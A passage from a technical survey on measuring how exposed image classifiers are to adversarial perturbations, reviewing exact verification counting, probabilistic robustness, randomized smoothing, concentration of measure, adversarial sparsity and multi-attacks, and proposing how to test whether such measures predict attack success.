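For very small networks, an evaluator can compute the share exactly. *The #DNN-Verification Problem* (Marzari, Corsi and colleagues, 2023) does this with repeated calls to a formal verifier. The evaluator specifies a range for each input number and a condition that counts as an error. Together, the ranges form a box. The verifier checks whether any input in the box produces an error and whether any produces a correct answer. If none produces an error, the box's share is 0, and if none produces a correct answer, its share is 1. Otherwise, the algorithm cuts the box in half and repeats the checks on each half. The share for the original box is the total size of the boxes that are entirely wrong, divided by the size of the original box.

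Marzari and colleagues illustrate this with a tiny network that takes two inputs, each between 0 and 1 in steps of 0.01. Of the 10,201 possible input pairs, 8,951 (87.7%) violate the condition.

The number of boxes grows quickly because the algorithm must keep cutting wherever the boundary passes. Marzari and colleagues prove that the problem is #P-complete, so it is as hard as counting all the solutions of a logical formula, which nobody knows how to do efficiently. For a network with two inputs and two layers of 32 units, exact counting took between 196 and 234 minutes. With five inputs, it had not finished after 24 hours. Cutting each of an image's 3,072 dimensions once would produce 2^3,072 boxes.

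The faster method examines only one small box at a time. It samples some errors in the box, cuts the box so that about half of them lie on each side, and keeps one side at random. It repeats this until the remaining box is small enough to count its errors exactly, then doubles the count once for every cut. Each cut has an even chance of keeping any remaining error, so the estimate is correct on average even if the cuts divide the errors unevenly.

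To turn this average into a guarantee, the method runs 350 times, lowers each result by about 1.4% and keeps the smallest. A single result can easily be too high, but the probability that all 350 are too high is below 2⁻⁷, or 0.8%. The smallest result is therefore a lower bound on the misclassified share with at least 99.2% confidence. Counting correctly classified inputs the same way gives an upper bound. The two bounds hold together with at least 98.4% confidence, slightly less than the 99% that Marzari and colleagues state for the interval.

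For one two-input network, the method bounded the share between 19.7% and 22.6% in 42 minutes. The exact calculation took 234 minutes and gave 20.78%. For one of the ACAS Xu networks, which have five inputs and advise aircraft on avoiding collisions, the method gave bounds of 2.35% and 5.22% on the share of inputs in the tested range that violated a safety property. But a network with ten inputs took five hours. The method also relies on errors found by uniform sampling to guide its cuts. When errors are as rare as in the running example, sampling would find none, and the bounds could be very loose.

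### Accepting a small share of errors

Robey, Chamon and colleagues (2022), in *Probabilistically Robust Learning*, call a classifier probabilistically robust at an input if the share of nearby inputs it misclassifies is at most a tolerance ρ. Setting ρ to 0.01 requires correct answers for at least 99% of the perturbations. Their training method draws random perturbations of each image and minimises the average loss over the fraction ρ with the highest loss.

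They tested it on CIFAR-10 with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 and perturbations drawn uniformly within it:

| Training | Accuracy on unaltered images | Accuracy under PGD | Images with a share of at most 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.38% | 1.25% | 79.17% |
| Adversarial, with PGD | 84.38% | 47.07% | 82.32% |
| Probabilistically robust | 93.82% | 0.71% | 88.55% |

The new method has the best result in the last column and loses almost no accuracy on unaltered images, but it performs the worst of the three methods against an actual attack.

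Both can be true. In the running example, a flat boundary cuts off 1% of the ball when it lies 2.33 standard deviations, or 0.021, from the input. A classifier can therefore pass at a tolerance of 1% even when its boundary is only 4% of the budget away, and the running example passes easily.

Robey and colleagues prove a related result for two normally distributed classes and a linear classifier. For any fixed tolerance above zero, the loss of accuracy shrinks in proportion to 1/√d as the dimension d grows, but at zero tolerance it does not shrink. They present this as avoiding the usual trade-off between accuracy and robustness. That holds for a system that faces random disturbances, but the result is of little use against an attacker, because the loss vanishes only as the robustness requirement becomes very easy to meet.

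Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir (2026), in *Probabilistic Adversarial Training*, derive an upper limit on the share that a training program can lower. They express it through the difference between two probability distributions, but most of the terms cancel, leaving

share ≤ (average loss on random perturbations) / (lowest loss at which the classifier errs).

The classifier can err only if it gives the correct class a probability of one half or less, so with the usual logarithmic loss the denominator is at least 0.69. An average loss of 0.01 therefore limits the share to 1.4%. For this bound to show that the share is as small as 1.5 × 10⁻⁸, the average loss would have to be about 10⁻⁸.

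Their method draws perturbations that are both short and harmful, then gives less weight to the most harmful ones. Each example's weight is proportional to e^(−c·loss), where c is a constant. With c = 1, two examples with losses of 1 and 3 receive 88% and 12% of the weight. Zhang and colleagues report that the method consistently improves probabilistic robustness, and that adding the same weights to adversarial training with PGD improves it too. In the exact version of their formula, though, the weights cancel the preference for harmful perturbations, leaving the average loss on random noise. Given how Robey and colleagues' network performed against PGD, a gain in probabilistic robustness still needs a separate test against an attack.

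### What a finite sample can guarantee

Mu and Lim (2025), in *Get Global Guarantees*, object that no finite number of samples can verify that a share lies below a tolerance. If an evaluator draws 300 random perturbations and sees no errors, the share could still be 2%, though this is unlikely. The evaluator can claim with 95% confidence that the share is below 1%, because a share of 1% or more would produce at least one error in 300 draws about 95% of the time. Claiming a share below 1.5 × 10⁻⁸ with the same confidence would take 200 million draws without an error.

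A practical guarantee therefore needs a confidence level as well as a tolerance. Mu and Lim find the result hard to interpret because it nests three probabilities. It describes how often, across inputs, the evaluator can be confident that the chance of an error is small. They also object that the tolerance needs justifying. They propose measuring tower robustness instead, which they estimate with hypothesis tests. Their objection is a sound warning about reporting, but a confidence level is a normal part of any estimate from samples, and needing one does not make the share ill-defined.

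Anyone estimating a very small probability also has to consider which mistakes matter. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) addresses this question for small language models, which produce text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Parulekar and Liu estimate how often a particular token would be the model's top choice, for probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. The inputs are drawn at random from a given distribution of texts, not made by perturbing one particular text.

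Splitting is difficult to apply directly to text because text can't be changed in tiny steps. Existing searches through possible texts often find no input that produces the token, so their estimate is zero. Parulekar and Liu instead apply splitting to the numbers in the model's final layer, which can vary continuously. They first fit a distribution to the values that real texts produce there, so the estimate can be wrong if the fit is poor.

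Parulekar and Liu's method did better than the strongest existing one on models with one and four layers, and about equally well on a model with two, when overestimates and underestimates were penalized about equally. The existing method tended to overestimate, and it could do better when underestimates were penalized much more. One standard penalty, the Itakura–Saito loss, is 6.7 for an estimate ten times too low and 1.4 for one ten times too high. It is infinite for an estimate of zero, so they designed a penalty that stays finite and lets the evaluator choose how much more to penalize underestimates. An evaluator checking for catastrophic failures may reasonably prefer the method that tends to overestimate.

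### From a share to a guaranteed distance

Even if only a small share of nearby inputs is misclassified, some of them may be very close to the original input. Suppose a classifier is correct everywhere near an input except in a ball of radius 0.01, whose nearest point is 0.01 from the input. In 3,072 dimensions, random noise will almost never land in that ball, but an attacker can reach it with a perturbation only slightly longer than 0.01.

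Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, get round this by changing the classifier. Their smoothed classifier adds normally distributed noise, with standard deviation σ for each number, to many copies of the input. It runs the original classifier on all of them and returns the most common answer. With two classes, if the original gives the most common answer with probability p, the smoothed classifier's answer cannot change for any ℓ2 perturbation shorter than

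R = σ Φ⁻¹(p),

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of Φ. With σ = 0.25 and p = 0.99, R is 0.58.

The proof establishes how far an attacker could shift the noise without changing the answer. Among all classifiers that give the right answer with probability p around the input, a shift δ reduces that probability most for one with a flat boundary perpendicular to δ. For that classifier, the probability falls to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖/σ), which stays above one half as long as ‖δ‖ is less than R. The probability is at least this high for any other classifier, so the guarantee needs no assumption about the network. Cohen and colleagues also prove that no larger radius follows from p alone.

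In the running example, noise with a standard deviation of σ crosses the boundary with probability Φ(−0.05/σ), so p is Φ(0.05/σ) and R is 0.05 for every choice of σ. Smoothing doesn't change a linear classifier's answers, and the guaranteed radius is the true distance to the boundary. For a network, the original and smoothed classifiers can differ. The tiny ball of errors described above has little effect on the average over the noise, so the smoothed classifier can have a guaranteed radius of 0.5 while the original still has an evasion just over 0.01 away. An evaluator therefore can't use R as a guarantee for a system that runs without the noise.

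The guarantee also costs accuracy, as Cohen and colleagues' results on ImageNet show. For each radius they chose the best noise level:

| Guaranteed radius | Noise level σ | Accuracy on unaltered images | Correct with that guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 67% | 49% |
| 1.0 | 0.50 | 57% | 37% |
| 2.0 | 0.50 | 57% | 19% |
| 3.0 | 1.00 | 44% | 12% |

A perturbation of length 1 could change 1,000 pixel values by 8 brightness steps each.

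The evaluator has to estimate p by sampling, which limits the radius R. If 10,000 noisy copies all get the same answer, then p is at least 0.9993 with 99.9% confidence, and R is 3.2σ. Ten times as many copies would raise R only to 3.8σ.

Sutton and colleagues argue that certifying robustness with random noise is inefficient in high dimensions, because it would take exponentially many samples to see one error. This applies when the noise vector is about as long as the largest perturbation the attacker can make. Cohen and colleagues use much longer noise vectors, with a length of about 97 for an ImageNet image at σ = 0.25, compared with a guaranteed radius of 0.5. At that scale, errors are common enough to measure with a modest number of samples, and the difficulty is getting a network to classify such noisy images correctly.

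### Does a small error region lie near most inputs?

Concentration of measure gives another link between share and distance, based on the share of all inputs that the classifier gets wrong. In some high-dimensional spaces, nearly every point lies close to any region that holds a fair part of the probability. Suppose each input consists of 3,072 independent standard normal numbers, and a classifier errs on 1% of inputs. Whatever the shape of the error region, at least half of all inputs lie within a distance of 2.33 from it, and at least 99% lie within 4.65. A typical input has a length of about 55, so for almost every input, some change smaller than a tenth of its length would move it into the error region.

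Sutton and colleagues analyse a case where accuracy is high but evasions are still close to the inputs. Two classes fill balls of radius 1 whose centres are 0.1 apart, and a flat boundary runs midway between them. If inputs are spread evenly over each ball in 3,072 dimensions, their theorems guarantee an accuracy of at least 98.9% and an evasion within 0.15 of all but about one input in 10 million.

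Whether images behave like this is a separate question, and Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues tested it. They start from a theorem by Shafahi and colleagues about inputs whose values all lie between 0 and 1, so that they fill a cube. Suppose a class has a probability density of at most U, and the classifier assigns less than half of the cube to it. Then an input from the class is either misclassified already or has an evasion within an ℓ2 distance of ε, with probability at least

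1 − U e^(−πε²) / (2πε).

If a class were spread evenly over the whole cube, U would be 1, and at least 99.3% of its inputs would either have an evasion within a distance of 1 or already be misclassified. But if a class occupies only a small part of the cube, its density there must be high, which makes U large and the guarantee worthless.

Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues tested which case applies by fitting a box around the images of each class, aligned with the directions in which those images vary most, and calculating its volume. For photographs of vegetable seeds at 32 by 32 pixels, the average class fitted in a box with a volume of about e^(−0.80 × 3,072), or 10⁻¹⁰⁶⁷. Such a small volume implies a density so high that the formula gives no guarantee until ε reaches about 28, roughly half the distance between opposite corners of the cube. One of their networks, using larger images of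 the same seeds, misclassified images after perturbations of about 0.93. The boxes were even smaller at higher resolutions, and two other image collections gave similar results.

The measurement is rough. Each class had only 300 original photographs, which the researchers expanded to at least 30,000 with flips, crops, rotations and similar changes, because a box fitted to fewer images than dimensions has no volume. Altered copies of 300 photographs may well fill less space than the full class does. But the theorem would guarantee something at a distance of 1 only if the true figure were about 0.001 instead of 0.80, and an error that large seems unlikely.

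The assumptions behind this theorem therefore fail for these images, but that does not make the classifiers safe. Pal and colleagues proved that a robust classifier can exist only if at least one class is concentrated in a very small volume. The classes must also lie far enough apart, which Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues consider generally intractable to check for real images. Their attacks still needed less change per pixel as the images grew. They leave open whether the cause is the geometry of the data or the design of the networks.

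## Measuring how far a search can be restricted and still succeed

The adversarial share measures how often random guesses succeed, but most attackers search for perturbations that work. *How Many Perturbations Break This Model?* (Olivier and Raj, 2022) proposes adversarial sparsity, a measure that combines guessing and searching. The evaluator confines a gradient attack to a randomly placed part of the allowed perturbations and finds how large that part must be before the attack succeeds. Higher sparsity means that successful perturbations are harder to find.

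### A cone around a random direction

With an ℓ2 budget, the attack searches a cone. For each input, the evaluator does the following:

1. Draw a random direction v.
2. Run PGD on perturbations that lie within an angle α of v.
3. If the attack succeeds, try a smaller angle, and if it fails, try a larger one. Starting from the range 0 to 180 degrees, ten rounds of binary search narrow the answer to within 0.2 degrees.
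4. Repeat for 100 directions and average the angles.

Olivier and Raj count only perturbations that use the whole budget, because strong attacks like PGD nearly always do. With 20 PGD steps per search, one image takes 20,000 gradient calculations, or a few seconds on a graphics card. To keep the attack inside the cone, the program shrinks the part of the perturbation perpendicular to v after each step. The published formula leaves the perturbation slightly outside the cone. With a limit of 20 degrees, it moves a perturbation at 30 degrees to 21.6. If the code does the same, the measured angles are a little too small. A weak attack needs a wider cone to succeed, which makes the measured angles too large and the classifier look safer than it is.

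In the running example, a random direction in 3,072 dimensions is almost exactly perpendicular to u, the direction of the boundary. A perturbation of length ε along v therefore gets no closer to the boundary. Tilting it by α towards u moves it ε sin α closer, so it arrives when

α = arcsin(r/ε) = arcsin(0.1) = 5.7 degrees.

A cone that narrow contains less than 10⁻³⁰⁰⁰ of the allowed perturbations, yet about half of all such cones include a successful perturbation. Random guessing over the whole ball would succeed once in 67 million tries.

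A hundred directions are enough because the angle hardly varies between them. Its standard deviation is about 1 degree in the running example, and Olivier and Raj found at most 0.022 radians, or 1.3 degrees, on real networks. With a standard deviation of 1.3 degrees, the 95% margin of error for the average is about 0.25 degrees, twice the margin they state.

### Counting free pixel values

For an ℓ∞ budget, the evaluator starts from a random corner of the allowed set, where every pixel value has moved up or down by the full ε. The attacker may then choose the direction of change for m randomly selected pixel values, while the rest stay fixed. Sparsity is the smallest m at which the attack succeeds, averaged over many random corners and selections.

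The allowed set has 2ⁿ corners, where n is the number of pixel values. Suppose k of them succeed and lie at random places. With m values free, the attacker can reach 2^m corners, which on average include k·2^(m−n) successful ones. That number reaches 1 when

m = n − log₂ k.

Olivier and Raj prove that the expected sparsity lies between a quarter of this value and this value plus 1.6. In practice, the expected sparsity is very close to this value.

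Because of the logarithm, even a large change in the number of successful perturbations changes the measure only slightly. If a defence removes 99% of them, log₂ k falls by log₂ 100, so sparsity rises by only 6.6 pixel values out of 3,072. Sparsity still reflects the improvement, whereas robust accuracy would stay at zero.

### What if the successes are not scattered?

The formula depends on the successes being scattered evenly, but a flat boundary puts them all on one side. Suppose the gradient's entries are all the same size and the boundary lies at a tenth of the ℓ∞ budget. The effects of the fixed pixel values cancel out on average, so the attacker needs to control a tenth of the 3,072 values, or about 307. This agrees with Godfrey and colleagues' scaling law for ℓ∞ attacks on a subset of pixels. The table compares this arrangement with random scatter and adds an example from Olivier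 and Raj in which a single pixel value determines whether the attack succeeds.

| Share of corners that succeed | Arrangement | Free pixel values needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 67 million | scattered at random | 26 |
| 1 in 67 million | beyond a flat boundary | 307 |
| 1 in 6.7 billion | scattered at random | 33 |
| 1 in 6.7 billion | beyond a flat boundary | 349 |
| half | scattered at random | about 1 |
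| half | one pixel value decides | 768 |

Sparsity can differ more than tenfold between classifiers with the same number of successful perturbations. Moving a flat boundary back until 99% of the successes disappear raises sparsity by 42 instead of 6.6. An evaluator cannot convert a measured sparsity into a number of successful perturbations without knowing how those perturbations are arranged.

For ℓ2 attacks, Olivier and Raj replace the isolated successes with k round patches of equal angular radius β. Sparsity then depends on both k and β. The running example has a single patch with a radius of 84.3 degrees, so a typical random direction lies 5.7 degrees from its edge. It would take more than 10³⁰⁰⁰ randomly scattered isolated successes to give the same angle. Olivier and Raj acknowledge that sparsity compares the sizes of two classifiers' adversarial sets only if the patches have similar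 radii. They assume this in their experiments and leave measuring the radii to future work.

### Robust networks with similar angles

The main experiments use CIFAR-10 with an ℓ2 budget of 0.5 and an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. Each sparsity figure is an average over only the first 1,000 test images on which the attack could fool the classifier.

| Network | Robust accuracy, ℓ2 | Angle | Robust accuracy, ℓ∞ | Free pixel values |
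|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 0% | 10.3° | 0% | 57 |
| Adversarial training with PGD | 67.3% | 31.7° | 47.2% | 277 |
| Rade and Moosavi's defence | 76.2% | 29.5° | 57.5% | 209 |
| Gowal and colleagues' defence, extra data | 80.5% | 33.8° | 62.5% | 215 |
| Rebuffi and colleagues' defence, extra data | 82.3% | 33.3° | 62.9% | 213 |
| Rebuffi and colleagues' defence | 80.4% | 31.2° | 65.8% | 202 |

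Adversarial training roughly triples the angle. Among the defended networks, though, higher accuracy does not bring higher sparsity, and in ℓ∞ the most accurate network has the lowest sparsity. Olivier and Raj suggest that better training first protects the images that were already hardest to attack, which removes them from the average. For example, if a network has four vulnerable images with angles of 10, 20, 30 and 50 degrees, the average is 27.5 degrees. If a better network protects the fourth image and changes nothing else, the average falls to 20 degrees.

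The same selection could explain why the defended networks' angles are so similar. If boundaries are flat and the vulnerable images' distances are spread evenly between zero and the budget, the average of arcsin(r/ε) is 32.7 degrees, whatever share of images is vulnerable. The adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks that Olivier and Raj tested in ℓ2 all have angles between 29.5 and 33.8 degrees. The undefended network's angle also fits a flat boundary about 0.09 away. For comparison, Paiton and colleagues' ordinary network, which has a different design, could be evaded within a distance of 0.1 on nearly half of its images. In ℓ2, measuring sparsity may therefore add little information beyond the boundary distance.

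The ℓ∞ results don't fit this explanation. If the boundary were flat and distances were evenly spread, an attacker starting from a random corner would need to be able to change about half of the 3,072 pixel values. Against the defended networks, the attacker needed only 202 to 277.

On ImageNet, with an ℓ2 budget of 1, an ordinary ResNet-50 had an angle of 11.1 degrees. Two adversarially trained networks had similar angles, 24.4 and 23.8 degrees, although their robust accuracies differed, at 39.5% and 53.4%. Both angles are well below the 32.7 degrees that evenly spread distances would give. On CIFAR-10, Olivier and Raj also tested a vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches. Its angle was 10.5 degrees, close to the ordinary ResNet-18's. This is evidence against earlier claims that transformers are more robust.

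### Defences that stronger attacks had broken

Sparsity may be most useful when every classifier being compared has zero robust accuracy. A defence that fails completely against strong attacks may still remove some evasions, or it may only make them harder for weaker attacks to find. Olivier and Raj tested three defences that process the image before classification: JPEG compression, feature squeezing (which uses fewer brightness levels) and spatial smoothing (which blends neighbouring pixels).

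| Defence | Accuracy on unaltered images | Angle | Free pixel values |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88% | 10.3° | 56.8 |
| JPEG compression | 77.1% | 9.2° | 80.9 |
| Feature squeezing | 87.8% | 10.2° | 60.1 |
| Spatial smoothing | 74% | 8.4° | 77.7 |
| Squeezing and smoothing | 74.5% | 10.0° | 86.6 |

None of them helps against ℓ2 attacks. Against ℓ∞ attacks, JPEG compression adds 24 pixel values and smoothing adds 21, compared with 220 for adversarial training with PGD. Sparsity varies so much between images that its average over 1,000 images has a standard error of about 1.7. Squeezing's gain of 3.3 could therefore be chance, but the other gains are too large for that.

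Olivier and Raj conclude that JPEG compression and smoothing stop some real perturbations, arguing that a defence that only masks gradients would not raise sparsity. That argument holds only if the confined attack gets past the masking. Their attack used a differentiable version of JPEG and, for the other two defences, treated the processing as leaving the gradient unchanged. If these approximations weakened PGD even slightly, it would need more free pixel values, and the defence would look more effective than it is. Repeating the measurement with more steps or a better-adapted attack would help to show whether the higher sparsity comes from real protection or from a weakened attack.

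### Data augmentation without adversarial training

Data augmentation trains a network on altered copies of its training images. Networks trained this way without adversarial training had no robust accuracy, but their sparsity differed.

| Augmentation | Angle | Free pixel values |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10.3° | 56.8 |
| Cropping and resizing | 12.9° | 64.0 |
| CutMix (pastes a patch from another image) | 10.6° | 50.8 |
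| Mixup (blends two images) | 9.0° | 71.1 |
| RICAP (joins pieces of four images) | 15.6° | 105 |

RICAP nearly doubles the number of pixel values an attacker needs. Olivier and Raj take this as evidence that augmentation can increase robustness by itself. They call CutMix the only exception to a general improvement, though Mixup also lowers the ℓ2 angle.

Earlier work by Rebuffi and colleagues ranked these methods by how much they help adversarial training, with CutMix best and RICAP worst. An evaluator who used sparsity to choose an augmentation for adversarial training would have picked the wrong one. Olivier and Raj suggest that augmentation interferes with adversarial training and that RICAP might do better without that interference, but their measurements do not test this.

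### Larger budgets and later uses

Olivier and Raj also recommend sparsity as a smoother measure than robust accuracy. At large ℓ2 budgets, an ordinary network and an adversarially trained one both have robust accuracy near zero, but the adversarially trained network's sparsity is more than five times higher. For a flat boundary at distance r and a large budget ε, the angle in radians is roughly r/ε, so a fivefold difference in sparsity means that one boundary is five times further away.

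A plot of accuracy against budget would also show that difference. *Adversarial Frontiers* (2026) argues that this whole curve, estimated with minimum-distance attacks, should be the main tool for evaluating robustness. Measuring sparsity is worth the extra work only if it distinguishes classifiers with similar curves.

*Quadratic Upper Bound for Boosting Robustness* (You and Lee, 2025) uses sparsity to evaluate a new loss function for fast adversarial training, which generates each training attack in a single step. The new loss increased ℓ∞ sparsity for every method compared, at budgets from 4/255 to 16/255. Robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack rose from 37.2% to 41.5% for one method, FGSM-CKPT, but fell from 43.3% to 38.5% for another, FGSM-RS, so the two measures appear to conflict for FGSM-RS. ℓ∞ sparsity counts free pixel values and can change when the average distance to the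 nearest successful attack does not, although You and Lee describe sparsity as that distance.

### One perturbation for many images

*Multi-attacks* (Fort, 2023) tests the attacker's freedom by adding demands on the perturbation instead of restricting the search. A multi-attack is a single perturbation P that can be added to n different images to make the classifier assign each one a class the attacker chose for it. For example, the same P might make the classifier label a cat as a tree and a house as a dinosaur. Fort finds P by following the gradient of the loss averaged over all the images, with each image's chosen class as its label.

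The main experiments used a ResNet50 with 1,000 ImageNet classes and CIFAR-10 images enlarged to 224 by 224 pixels. After 200 steps, the attack succeeded on every image in batches of up to about 160. In larger batches, it succeeded on more images in total but failed on some.

This requires more than a universal perturbation, which *Compositional Targeted Multi Label Universal Perturbations* (2025) describes as a single perturbation that makes a classifier mislabel many images. It also differs from the "multi-target" attacks in *Dual-Flow* (2025), where one trained generator produces a separate perturbation for each image and target class.

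Fort uses multi-attacks to estimate how many separate class regions surround an image. In his model, each image has N regions nearby, and a random perturbation takes it into one of them. With C classes, the chance of hitting the right class is 1/C for one image and 1/Cⁿ for all n. For at least one perturbation to work, there must be about

N ≈ Cⁿ

regions. With 1,000 classes and 100 images, N is 10³⁰⁰. With 160 images it is 10⁴⁸⁰, so the estimate is extremely sensitive to how many images the search can handle.

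### Does the region count follow?

A multi-attack can exist without a huge number of regions around any image. Suppose 100 images each have a single flat boundary at a distance of 0.05, and the directions to these boundaries are mutually perpendicular. A step of 0.05 in one image's direction takes that image to its boundary and brings the others no closer to theirs. Adding all 100 steps gives a perturbation of length 0.05 × √100 = 0.5, and leaving out an image's step leaves its label unchanged. With a budget just above 0.5, the attacker can choose any combination of changed and unchanged labels. Fort's formula with two classes gives 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, regions around each image, but each image has only two.

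The formula counts combinations of labels across all the images. It gives the number of regions around one image only under the toy model, where the attacker must find a lucky region among N random ones. A gradient attack can instead adjust P for each image separately, as long as the images' boundary directions differ enough.

Fort's own test with copies of a single image also raises doubts about the count. He added different random noise to each of 64 copies and tried to find one perturbation that would make the network assign each copy to a different class. The copies behaved like separate images only when the noise was so strong that the network gave the original class almost no probability. With weak noise, the attack could not separate them.

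His other experiments examine the inputs around individual images more directly. He found a straight line from an image of a ship that passed through ten chosen classes in turn, so the classifier's regions can be varied. On another line, starting from an image of a bird, the network gave the same wrong class at every multiple of the perturbation from 1 to about 160. At least some regions are therefore very long in one direction, which does not fit the idea of countless tiny cells.

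The perturbations were also large. Even at 224 by 224 pixels, where they were smallest, their ℓ∞ norms were well above the usual budget of 8/255, so most of the regions they reached may lie outside what an evaluator would normally allow.

Two comparisons in the paper do not depend on the region count. Fort averaged the scores of up to ten small CIFAR-10 networks and found that the more networks he combined, the fewer images he could attack at once. A network trained on randomly assigned labels was easier to attack than one trained on the real labels. The number of images that one perturbation can control can be used to compare two classifiers' exposure, provided that the search and the perturbation size are the same for both.

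Fort argues that so many regions make it virtually impossible to defend a classifier by adding every adversarial example to its training data. But adversarial training moves the boundary away in many directions at once without needing every example, so a large number of regions would not by itself rule out a defence. Fort calls for more rigorous theory to determine the count, and no independent test of it appears to have been published by 2026.

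## Testing whether an exposure measure predicts attack results

The direction count, the adversarial share and adversarial sparsity all describe the region around an input. An evaluator who uses one of them to choose between classifiers also assumes that the classifier with the better value will do better against attacks that were not used to compute it. Testing this assumption requires a set of classifiers, a second attack and a simpler measure as a baseline. The obvious baseline is the boundary distance r, which minimum-distance attacks already estimate.

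### Why distance is the measure to beat

On a flat boundary, all these measures depend only on r, the ℓ2 budget ε and the number of input dimensions d. At most (ε/r)² mutually perpendicular directions cause an error. An attacker confined to random dimensions needs about d(r/ε)² of them. The adversarial share is about Φ(−r√d/ε), and a cone around a random direction must open to an angle of about arcsin(r/ε). The table applies these formulas to four hypothetical classifiers with d = 3,072 and ε = 0.5.

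| Boundary distance | Adversarial directions | Random dimensions needed | Adversarial share | Angle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.025 | 400 | 8 | 0.3% | 2.9° |
| 0.05 | 100 | 31 | 1.5 × 10⁻⁸ | 5.7° |
| 0.1 | 25 | 123 | below 10⁻²⁸ | 11.5° |
| 0.25 | 4 | 768 | below 10⁻¹⁶⁸ | 30° |

Every column puts the classifiers in the same order, so at a fixed budget and input size, each measure predicts an attack's ranking of them exactly as well as distance does. A strong correlation between the direction count and attack success would not show that the count is a better predictor than distance, because distance would correlate just as strongly.

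Averaging over images can make the count of adversarial directions appear to contain information beyond boundary distance, even when it contains none. Suppose classifier A has boundary distances of 0.05 and 0.45 on two test images, and classifier B has 0.2 on both. A looks safer by average distance, 0.25 against 0.2. But A has 100 adversarial directions on the first image and 1 on the second, an average of 50.5, while B has 6 on each, so A looks much more exposed by the count. The two averages disagree only because the count gives more weight to the image close to the boundary. A fair baseline therefore puts each image's distance into the flat-boundary formula and averages the results.

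### Where a measure could do better

An exposure measure can differ from these formulas if the boundary bends within the budget or if several error regions surround the input. For example, one classifier might have a single flat boundary at a distance of 0.05, and another might have 100 at that distance in perpendicular directions.

| | One boundary | 100 boundaries |
|---|---|---|
| Boundary distance | 0.05 | 0.05 |
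| Directions found by greedy search | 1 | 100 |
| Adversarial share | 1 in 67 million | 1 in 670,000 |
| Average angle | 5.7° | about 3.1° |

These two classifiers have the same boundary distance but differ on the other measures. Whether the difference matters depends on the attacker. A perfect attacker always finds the nearest evasion, so an evaluator who knew every boundary distance exactly could calculate true robust accuracy at any budget, and no exposure measure could make that calculation more accurate.

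The evaluator can only estimate the distances, and a weak search overestimates them. An exposure measure computed by another method might reveal the overestimate. The size of the error regions could also matter against attackers who cannot find the nearest evasion, such as those with limited queries.

The adversarial share is by definition the success rate of random guesses, so showing that it predicts that rate would prove nothing. A better test would use an attack whose success rate does not follow from that definition, such as Square Attack with a query limit or an attack prepared on a substitute model.

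### A procedure for the test

1. Collect at least 20 classifiers that take the same kind of input, including groups that differ in only one training setting.
2. Divide the test images into two halves. On the first half, estimate the boundary distances with a strong minimum-distance attack and compute the exposure measure.
3. Put the distances into the flat-boundary formula and average the results for each classifier. This is the baseline.
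4. Write down the rankings that the measure and the baseline predict.
5. On the second half, run a different kind of attack, or the same attack at a different budget, and rank the classifiers by its success.
6. Check which prediction comes closer to the result. Then check whether the measure still predicts the ranking among classifiers with similar distances.

Kendall's rank correlation, τ, is a common way to compare two rankings. It is the share of classifier pairs that are in the same order in both rankings minus the share that are in opposite orders. It ranges from −1 to 1. With no ties, a τ of 0.6 means that 80% of pairs are in the same order.

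Olivier and Raj's CIFAR-10 figures for sparsity and robust accuracy give a small worked example. They cover one undefended network and five defended ones.

| Networks compared | τ, ℓ2 | τ, ℓ∞ |
|---|---|---|
| Five defended | 0.4 | −0.6 |
| The same five and the undefended one | 0.6 | −0.07 |

Adding one obviously weak network raises both correlations, since sparsity ranks it correctly against each of the others. Neither figure for the five defended networks is strong evidence, because a measure unrelated to robustness would reach a τ of 0.4 or more on five networks about a quarter of the time. The comparison also differs from the test described above in that it averages sparsity over different images for each network and uses the same budgets for both quantities.

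### A small test in two dimensions

In the dissertation *A Metric For Machine Learning Vulnerability to Adversarial Examples*, Bradley (2022) set out to define a classifier's attack surface so that it would predict the classifier's general behaviour under attack. Bradley based the definition on earlier findings about adversarial examples and on the properties and shortcomings of various defences. The dissertation follows a two-page workshop paper of the same title by Bradley and Xu (2021).

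To test the metric, Bradley trained three neural networks and three support vector machines on three datasets, each made of random clusters of points in a plane. Training the same design on different data produced versions with different attack surfaces. Bradley then attacked them with a form of PGD that uses a line search to set each step's size, and recorded the classifiers' performance at a range of budgets. Bradley calls the result a limited validation.

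This design rightly varies the budget, because a metric that works at only one budget is of little use. But its inputs have only two numbers, and so at most two perpendicular directions, which leaves out most of what makes exposure hard to measure. In two dimensions, if a flat boundary lies at a tenth of the budget from the input, 44% of the allowed perturbations cross it, compared with 1 in 67 million for an input with 3,072 numbers. A random line through the two-number input reaches the boundary within the budget 94% of the time. Searching and guessing therefore give similar results in two dimensions, and a metric that predicts attacks well there could still fail on images.

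The datasets may also differ in how far apart their clusters are, which would change the distances to the decision boundary. To show that the metric adds information beyond these distances, an evaluator would need to rank the same classifiers by distance and compare how well the two rankings predict attack results.

### More than a thousand trained networks

Kim, Park and colleagues (2023) tested other measures in a much larger study, *Fantastic Robustness Measures*. They trained 1,344 networks on CIFAR-10, varying eight settings, including the network's design, the training method, the batch size, and whether training used extra data or stopped early. The training methods were ordinary training, adversarial training with PGD, and two variants of adversarial training, TRADES and MART.

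The study's main target was the robust generalisation gap, which is robust accuracy on the training images minus robust accuracy on the test images. The attack was PGD with ten steps and an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. The gap ranged from 0 to 70 percentage points. Some networks withstood the attack on every training image, but none exceeded 65% robust accuracy on the test images.

Kim and colleagues computed each measure on the training images, and some of them again on the attacked versions of those images. The measures describe the sizes of the weights, the margins, how smoothly the output changes, how sensitive the network is to changes in its weights, and the lengths of the gradients. They do not include the direction count, the adversarial share or sparsity. The table gives τ for six of the measures. The last column is based only on comparisons between networks with a similar average loss on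 attacked training images.

| Measure | Test robust accuracy | Gap, all networks | Gap, similar loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability margin on attacked images | 0.60 | 0.79 | 0.13 |
| Weight change tolerated on attacked images | 0.61 | 0.59 | −0.19 |
| Change in output under attack | −0.45 | −0.45 | −0.09 |
| Local Lipschitzness (how fast the output changes near an image) | −0.40 | −0.23 | −0.11 |
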